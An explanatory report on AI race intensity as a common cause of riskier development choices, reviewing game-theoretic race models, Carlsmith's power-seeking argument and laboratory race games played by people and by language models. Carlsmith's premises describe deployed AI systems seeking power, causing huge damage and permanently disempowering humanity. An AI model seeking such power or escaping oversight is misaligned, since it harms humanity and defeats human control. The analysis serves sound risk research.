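# Competition among AI developers and states as a common cause of risky choices

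## What does it mean to call race intensity a common cause?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investment, staff and technical leadership. The United States and China compete over the same technology. Journalists, officials and researchers call both contests the "AI race". People in the field of AI safety have long worried that racing leads developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

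Competition could make four risky choices more likely at once: giving AI systems more autonomy, testing them less, releasing them earlier, and continuing when there is reason to pause. It would then be a common cause, meaning one factor that changes several outcomes and so makes them occur together more often than they would by chance. People who argue this way often conflate the claim that the risky choices tend to occur together with the claim that less competition would make all of them rarer. The second claim is much stronger, and even a great deal of evidence for the first can leave it unsettled.

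### The two races

The companies in the race are mostly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) in the lead. Two more American companies are spending heavily to catch up. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, while Elon Musk folded his AI company xAI into SpaceX and agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. Commentators disagree about how many companies are still in contention. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, counts two and puts OpenAI in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of new shares at a lower valuation than the last).

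*China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the Chinese companies narrowing the American lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

It is less clear that the American and Chinese governments are racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before the United States. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were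 racing. But they add that China may feel compelled to race if enough people come to believe that it already is.

### Race intensity

That last point is a reason to define the supposed cause by what the competitors expect. Race intensity here means how much an actor expects, at a given time, to gain by being ahead of its rivals or to lose by being behind. Each company or government has its own race intensity, which can differ between developers in the same market and can change within weeks. In July 2026, for instance, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances had intensified the pressure on American rivals.

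Race intensity depends on how much a developer gains by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, reviews why being first might be an advantage. The first company can patent its invention or keep it secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent. Followers have advantages too, because they can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the regulations are clear. Some economists hold that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. When they do, speed is worth less and race intensity is low, however many rivals there are.

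The size of the lead also matters. Askell and colleagues note that in a race without a finish line, where companies compete to stay ahead, a front-runner with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. AI development in 2026 looks much like this kind of race. Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) described developers frequently leapfrogging one another and quoted Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who expected a "constant race".

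### The four choices

Autonomy is the freedom an AI system has to act without a person approving each step. It matters most for AI agents, which use tools such as browsers and code to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In July 2026 Axios reported that engineers could give Anthropic's newest models a codebase of several million lines and leave them for days to rebuild old systems and check their own work "with shockingly little oversight".

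Testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behavior, especially before release. A developer would be making a risky choice if it cut its safety team's time with a finished model from eight weeks to two.

In an example of release timing from the end of 2025, *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* (Wrede, 2025) cited media reports that OpenAI planned to unveil a new model while Google's Gemini 3 was challenging its position. Developers can also delay releases. Axios noted that OpenAI had held back its model Sol during consultations with the government, a delay Axios called "voluntary", in quotation marks.

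Pausing here means stopping or slowing development so that safety work can catch up. The technology columnist Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) that the leading companies looked "sort of paused", like racing cars behind a safety car, but that no formal agreement to pause or slow down existed. A developer that keeps training because its rivals might not stop is refusing to pause. Governments can reason the same way. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

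None of these examples proves that rivalry was the reason. Engineers leave agents unsupervised for days partly because it saves them work, and they would still do so if only one company sold agents.

It is also an open question whether the four choices occur together. Askell and colleagues define responsible development to include testing, a willingness to delay release and a willingness to abandon an unsafe project, and for simplicity they treat it as something a company either does or does not do. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it assumes that these practices go together, which still needs to be tested. A company could test a model for months and then let it act with few restrictions inside customers' computers, or it could release a model early but tightly restrict what its agents can do.

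Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would cause several of the risky choices. They expect it to shorten the time for safety research, draw money and staff away from that research, and encourage programmers to loosen restraints on AI systems. Between states, they expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, possibly including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. They argue mostly from incentives and offer few measurements.

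### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Whether risky choices occur together matters because arguments for AI catastrophe usually have several steps, all of which must hold. The best-known worked version is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he was at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans. Competition comes up in the discussion of four of the six premises.

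| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Where competition comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Pressure to automate long-term work more and more fully |
| Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% | Rivalry makes some developers willing to deploy systems they know may be unsafe |
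| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Less careful actors go ahead, and others must follow or fall behind |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Safety has costs that put careful actors at a disadvantage |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

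Carlsmith describes the competitive mechanism as a loop. Time spent making a system safe can't be spent making it more capable, so a developer that would have taken that time if its position were secure accepts more risk to keep up. Its rivals then have a reason to accept more risk too, which gives the first developer a reason to accept even more, until each has either raised its tolerance for risk or dropped out. Carlsmith cautions that competition doesn't always have this effect. Drug companies also compete to be first, but drug safety hasn't collapsed, possibly because customers, regulators and courts keep the minimum standard high. Whether AI development resembles the drug industry in this respect is an empirical question.

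Carlsmith's method handles correlation soundly in principle, because each of the six probabilities it multiplies is conditional on the premises before it. (Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the premises as unconditional claims, whose probabilities can't be multiplied without knowing how the premises are related.) But people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, so Carlsmith warns that the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". The estimate can also be too low because a long list of premises tends to shrink the product, and because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range somewhat, but missed some of the correlations.

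Carlsmith's example of something that would make many systems safe or unsafe together is a technical factor, how easy alignment turns out to be. The table suggests that competition could be another such factor, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) would require an argument for this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* insists that every step towards catastrophe needs its own argument, that shared vulnerabilities need checking, and that multiplying a standard set of factors hides real differences between the routes to disaster.

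### How much a common cause changes the odds

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the stakes. Suppose race intensity is equally likely to be high or low, and each of the four risky choices has probability 0.8 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low. Suppose also that nothing else connects the choices.

Each choice, taken alone, then has probability 0.5. Someone who treated them as independent would put the chance of all four at 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The true figure is the average over the two states:

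½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = ½ × 0.4096 + ½ × 0.0016 = 0.2056

That is more than three times as much. Going through the choices one at a time gives the same answer and shows where the careless estimate goes wrong. The first risky choice has probability 0.5. But anyone who has seen it should think that race intensity is probably high (0.8 instead of 0.5), which raises the probability of the next risky choice to 0.68. The probability rises to about 0.76 for the third and about 0.79 for the fourth. Carlsmith thinks people do too little of this updating.

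The link could also be weaker, with each choice having probability 0.6 when race intensity is high and 0.4 when it is low. Each choice still has probability 0.5 overall, but the chance of all four is only 0.0776, about a quarter above the figure for independent choices. Competition is still a common cause here, but not a very important one. Its importance depends on how strong the link is, so showing that the link exists isn't enough.

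The average number of risky choices is two out of four in every version, but the common cause changes how often they occur together. With the strong bond, the chance of no risky choice also rises to 0.2056. Clustering is harmful mainly if the choices make one another worse, as they plausibly do when a developer that has ruled out stopping releases an agent early, with little testing and wide permissions.

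### Correlation and cause

All of these figures describe what an observer would see. They do not settle what would happen if somebody eased the race.

Suppose rapid technical progress drives both the race and the risky choices. It makes agents good enough to leave unsupervised, produces new models faster than testers can examine them, and increases what a developer loses by pausing. It also draws in rivals and raises the value of a lead, so race intensity is high exactly when progress is fast. An observer would record the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.2, and the same 0.2056. But an agreement that reduced the rivalry without slowing progress would not make the risky choices any less likely. Beliefs about how soon very capable AI will arrive, or how long a lead in it would last, could have the same role as technical progress.

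In a mixed case, each choice starts from a probability of 0.2, fast progress adds 0.3, and high race intensity adds another 0.3. The observer still sees 0.8 and 0.2.

| What drives the four choices | Chance of all four now | Chance of all four if race intensity is always low |
|---|---|---|
| Race intensity alone | 0.2056 | 0.0016 |
| Technical progress alone | 0.2056 | 0.2056 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.2056 | 0.032 |

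Even unlimited data on how often the choices coincide could not distinguish these three rows. The choices may also influence one another directly, since an earlier release leaves less time for tests. Formal race models, which treat developers as players in a game, can include these direct influences.

Four tests help to separate the possibilities, and the evidence in later sections has to face them:

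1. Each of the four choices responds to race intensity. If testing does and autonomy does not, competition may be a cause of thin testing, but it is not common to all four.
2. The choices move at about the same time. Some lag is to be expected, because a company can bring a release forward in days, while a safety team takes months to shrink.
3. The choices become less risky when race intensity falls.
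4. No other shared cause explains them better.

A fall in race intensity would be the most informative event, but probably also the rarest, since competition has mostly intensified. Even a clear fall could be misread, because a choice that competition caused may outlast the competition. Customers who have come to rely on autonomous agents will not give them up because two companies have called a truce. If autonomy stayed high after a truce, competition might still have raised it originally, but easing the race would no longer be enough to lower it.

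## What do formal race models predict for safety effort and for several choices at once?

Carlsmith described the effect of competition as a loop in which each developer accepts more risk because its rivals do. Mathematical versions of this loop go back to at least 2013. In a typical race model, each developer chooses how careful to be, and together these choices determine each developer's chance of winning and the overall chance of a disaster. The modeler then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own.

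Formal race models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and sometimes that a small change in those assumptions reverses the result. They can't show how real companies behave. Most race models predict that developers are less careful when more depends on winning. Their predictions differ on whether additional rivals have the same effect, and few of the models cover more than one choice.

### Capability, safety and enmity

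*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

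A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Enmity is one way to express race intensity, since it measures how much a team loses by coming second.

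Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. The n teams are then in identical positions and all choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, a loss of ε/n. The team keeps cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at

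s = μ/(en)

or takes full precautions if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk. Keeping enmity at 1 but increasing the number of teams to five raises the chance of disaster to 80%. A team's gain from cutting safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, but its expected loss shrinks as teams are added, because each team is less likely to win and, in this model, only the winner's carelessness can cause harm.

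More information can also raise the risk of disaster, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows anything about capabilities. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that finds itself weak cuts safety to compensate. It is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

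This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that rule, so that a small lead only improves a state's odds of winning. Public information is then less risky than private information, unless small leads are close to decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this can outweigh the extra danger when they discover they are close.

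### A fixed budget for speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

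In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would help explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

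Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. Extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work while also developing faster, but more dangerous when there are many.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives another reason why players race at an expected loss. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both players, whoever causes it. A player choosing between deploying first and letting the rival deploy first faces the same loss from a catastrophe either way, so that loss cancels out of the comparison. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither player, but it enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though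 they expect to lose by it.

The cancellation occurs only if the rival will deploy anyway and its system is just as dangerous. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The models differ largely in what each player believes the other will do. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar effect of beliefs when they warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough people think it is already racing.

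### When more rivals make the race safer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result from the fixed-budget model about the number of players. Polborn, one of the fixed-budget model's three authors, published it a year earlier. In this model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. For AI, Polborn interprets this as how much the system may do independently, so the model is more about autonomy than testing.

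Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, but they also make a catastrophe more likely. If any player crosses an unknown threshold, the catastrophe hits all of them. A player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for surviving without winning, and π for winning. Its chance of winning is its strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players. When α is high, a small lead in strength is nearly decisive.

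The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any other player can loosen its restrictions to that level and become stronger without adding danger. In equilibrium, therefore, all players have the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose they are. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, since one player's caution would not reduce the risk if the others had no restrictions. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium.

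Polborn works through an example in which risk rises in proportion to looseness and the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The formula gives these probabilities of catastrophe, as long as dropping all restrictions would be riskier still:

| Number of players | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Strength is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
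| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A developer with no rivals would take no risk, because it wins anyway. The race is most dangerous with two developers, and each additional developer makes it safer.

The results differ because the models disagree about whose carelessness adds to the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a team in a crowded race can largely ignore the danger of its own safety cuts. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions adds to the danger even if it loses, and "dead is dead", however many others die too. The expected harm to a player from its own small step towards recklessness therefore stays almost the same as the number of players grows. The benefit shrinks, because a small step is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. With N players, the benefit is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which falls from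 0.25 with two players to 0.09 with ten.

The players in Polborn's model also don't divide a common pool of resources, so a newcomer doesn't leave the others with less for safety. The result requires that the prize be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. If it is worth more, adding a third player to a two-player race makes the race riskier.

Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, in which more teams can lower the risk. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

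AI development has features of both kinds of model. Several companies operate powerful systems at the same time, and any of them could cause an accident, as in Polborn's model. But they also compete for the same chips and researchers, which is closer to a model with a fixed pool. So in theory, one can infer little from the number of competitors about how dangerous a race is.

Race intensity is a better guide to risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, risk rises with enmity. In Polborn's model, it rises with α, and a high enough α leads to complete recklessness even if the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

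### What it takes to accept one more month of delay

These models predict the direction of an effect but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate that size. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power (compute) to devote to making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

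Slower development lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to dangerous systems for more months. In Gan's main case the first effect is larger, so delay lowers the total hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

Suppose that all developers wait one more month. The hazard falls by V, which Gan calls the value of a month. Waiting costs each developer r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits come a month later, but nobody's odds of winning change. Under a rule that binds everyone, the developers accept the delay if V is at least r.

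Now suppose that one of N developers considers waiting alone. Its research accounts for only one Nth of the hazard, so the hazard falls by V/N. The delay still costs it r, and it also falls behind in the contest. Gan puts that loss at κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly the odds depend on arriving early, π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake, and (N − 1)/N is the rivals' combined chance of winning when all are level. The developer accepts the month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

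V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With this κ, a head start of a year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle is

3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

or about 8.3% a month, against 0.25% under a common rule. A month of delay that lowered the hazard by 5% would be well worth it for the three developers together, but none of them would accept it alone.

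In this scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when developers race, but would last 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff.

Two forces separate the race from the common rule. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Gan calculates what would happen without each of them:

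| | Hurdle for one more month | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates needs only a third of the reward to justify the same speed.

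Gan presents the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ to make the model reproduce an assumed race in which developers spend half their compute on capability research, so the 8.3% follows from that assumption. The exercise does show that impatience and the externality, which together account for only 0.75%, couldn't produce a race that fast by themselves.

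The contest's share of the gap also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second. The average is 44%, so the externality accounts for the larger part. Below about 12%, the developers would move at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a contest, because delay would add too little safety. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though estimates that assume a full-speed takeoff should be higher than general ones.

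Easing competition by making the prize smaller, or less dependent on arriving first, would lower race intensity, but each developer would still ignore most of the hazard it creates for others.

### Several choices at once

Between them, these models come close to all four choices, with some overlap.

| Model | What the developer chooses | Closest of the four choices | Effect of more rivals on risk |
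|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level, at the cost of speed | Testing | Higher, with an exception |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Testing and release timing, tied together | Higher |
| Tan | When to deploy | Release timing | None studied (two players) |
| Polborn | How loosely to restrict the technology | Autonomy | Lower beyond two players |
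| Gan | Compute for capability research | Slowing down or pausing | Higher in the calculated cases |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes even closer to modeling the decision to pause. In its model, two firms race, pace or pause depending on where they stand relative to a rising safety threshold.

Together, the models make it plausible that competition can affect testing, caution about autonomy, patience and willingness to pause. They don't show that it affects all four at once, because a model with a single safety variable can't show whether separate choices change together. Treating "safety level" as shorthand for all four assumes that they do. In a model with a fixed budget, spending more on speed necessarily leaves less for safety.

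Whether several choices move together depends on how they affect one another. Two choices are complements if making one raises the gain from the other, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. Suppose a developer is considering cutting its tests and giving its agents more autonomy. Each step adds 6 to its expected losses from accidents and lost trust, and each by itself raises its chance of winning by 0.1. The size of the prize represents the intensity of the race.

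Suppose the two steps are complements, so that one alone raises the chance of winning by 0.1 but both together raise it by 0.3. Each step costs 6. With a prize of 30, one step adds 3 to the developer's expected winnings and both add 9. Neither option covers its cost, so the developer takes no steps. With a prize of 50, one step adds 5, which is still less than its cost, but both add 15 and cost 12, so the developer goes straight from taking neither step to taking both.

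If the two steps are substitutes and together raise the chance of winning by only 0.12, a developer competing for a prize of 70 takes only one. The first step adds 7 to its expected winnings and costs 6, but the second would add just 1.4 and cost another 6. The developer would take both only if the prize were above 300.

| Combined rise in the chance of winning | Prize of 30 | Prize of 50 | Prize of 70 |
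|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (complements) | Neither | Both | Both |
| 0.2 (no effect on each other) | Neither | Neither | Both |
| 0.12 (substitutes) | Neither | Neither | One |

In the middle row, both steps become worthwhile at a prize of 60, but only because they cost the same. If one cost 4 and the other 8, the developer would take the first at a prize of 40 and the second at 80. A common cause can therefore produce changes that are years apart. A developer can, however, adopt complements together and also drop them together. In the top row, the developer reverses both steps when the prize falls from 50 to 30, if reversing them costs nothing.

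Cutting tests and releasing early are probably complements. Skipping a month of tests gains a developer little if the release date doesn't change, and an early date is hard to meet with full testing.

Cutting tests and adding autonomy could be complements or substitutes. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) is one of the few models in which firms compete on several technologies. An AI system completes a task only if it can handle the task's length and is also reliable enough, so its chance of success is the product of two probabilities. Where valuable tasks lie at the limit of both, greater reliability makes the ability to do long tasks more valuable. A company that sells agents for such work therefore has a commercial reason to check them more carefully as it gives them more freedom, which makes cutting tests and adding autonomy substitutes.

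The model also predicts that companies will compete in different ways in different markets. Coding tasks are long, but an agent can run tests, find its mistakes and try again, so companies selling coding agents gain most from better tools and longer runs. Companies selling agents for medical dosages or payments gain more from reliability, verification and monitoring, because an error there does harm before anyone can correct it. The same competitive pressure could therefore increase autonomy in one market and testing in another. But the added testing would cover failures that customers would notice. Tests for abilities that endanger other people, such as help with building weapons, do much less to sell a product, so a developer could cut them while expanding tests for the failures customers notice.

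Danger can also turn complements into substitutes. Suppose an untested agent with wide permissions is so accident-prone that the two steps together cost 18 instead of 12. The combined gain of 0.3 on a prize of 50 is worth only 15, so taking both steps is no longer worthwhile. But the developer is deterred only to the extent that it bears the accident losses itself, so the larger the hazard externality, the weaker the deterrent.

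*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who decide separately how much compute to buy for performance and how much to buy for safety. Their budgets are not fixed, so they can spend more on both at once. If compute becomes more expensive, identical developers buy less for each purpose, and whether the outcome is safer depends on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by more than 1%. In such a race, a growing safety budget would not by itself show that the risk was falling.

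Gan's model has a similar complication. It holds safety effort fixed, but Gan also calculates what happens if a rule makes every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The developers respond by racing faster, raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

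In a separate calculation, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%. The risk would fall to 63% if the developers kept their pace, but they speed up. Across the improvements that Gan tried, this speed-up cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

Skimping on safety and going fast are therefore substitutes in this model, because more safety makes speed less dangerous and more attractive. A rule that deals with one risky choice can push developers towards another. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an earlier model by Trager and colleagues that includes the same effect, called "risk compensation". In that model, the effect can completely cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, unless a developer already gets all the performance it can. Such a developer can't turn the extra safety into speed,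 so the risk falls.

Gan's figures for the 25% rule probably exaggerate how fast real companies would go. With 25% of compute going to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left for customers, and the developers in the model accept this only because revenue during the takeoff period doesn't count in their payoff. For the same reason, Gan notes, a developer that was free to choose would move its customers' compute into safety research. The model can therefore show only that competition increases speed when safety effort is fixed, not that it reduces safety effort.

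## Does competition lower safety or quality where it can be measured?

Race models predict what calculating players would do. Researchers can check these predictions in laboratory games, or in industries where competition varies and someone records quality. Competition lowers quality in some of these settings and raises it in others.

### People in an AI race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds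 and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

Only a player who wins or ties risks a setback, in which that player loses everything earned in the race but the rival is not harmed. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

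Under these rules even a tiny lead is valuable. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, nine from the rounds and the rest from splitting the prize. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected total of about 99 units. If both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect only 7.

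| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from the second round on | Expected units per player if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but found no such link.

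The 10% group, added later, played Unsafe significantly more often than the other two in a simple comparison. This is only weak evidence that people respond to risk. At 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so playing Unsafe is hardly reckless. The groups also took part at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe play was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

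The more interesting findings come from a regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest was that players who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. For a player in an average position, the odds of switching were about 80% higher. The link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in the type of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance.

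The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result is barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Each choice also depends on the whole history of the race, so these associations don't show that one move caused the next.

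A more basic limit is that the experiment held competition constant. Every participant had one rival and played for the same prize, so the results can't show whether people would have chosen Safe more often with less competition. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they varied only the private risk. Participants might have made some of their Unsafe choices without any race, since Unsafe pays more in every round, apart from the prize.

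### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

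Unlike the human experiment, this study varied the number of rivals. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races of three, 27% in races of four and 22% in races of five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with more players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

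Some models may also understand the game poorly. Pham and colleagues quizzed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The study is better evidence of how models and prompts differ than of how competition affects AI developers.

### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They compete to publish first, and the archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. This makes the field an unusually good place to measure how racing affects quality.

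In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how important each protein structure looked in advance by predicting its citations from characteristics such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of this measure were over 60% more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

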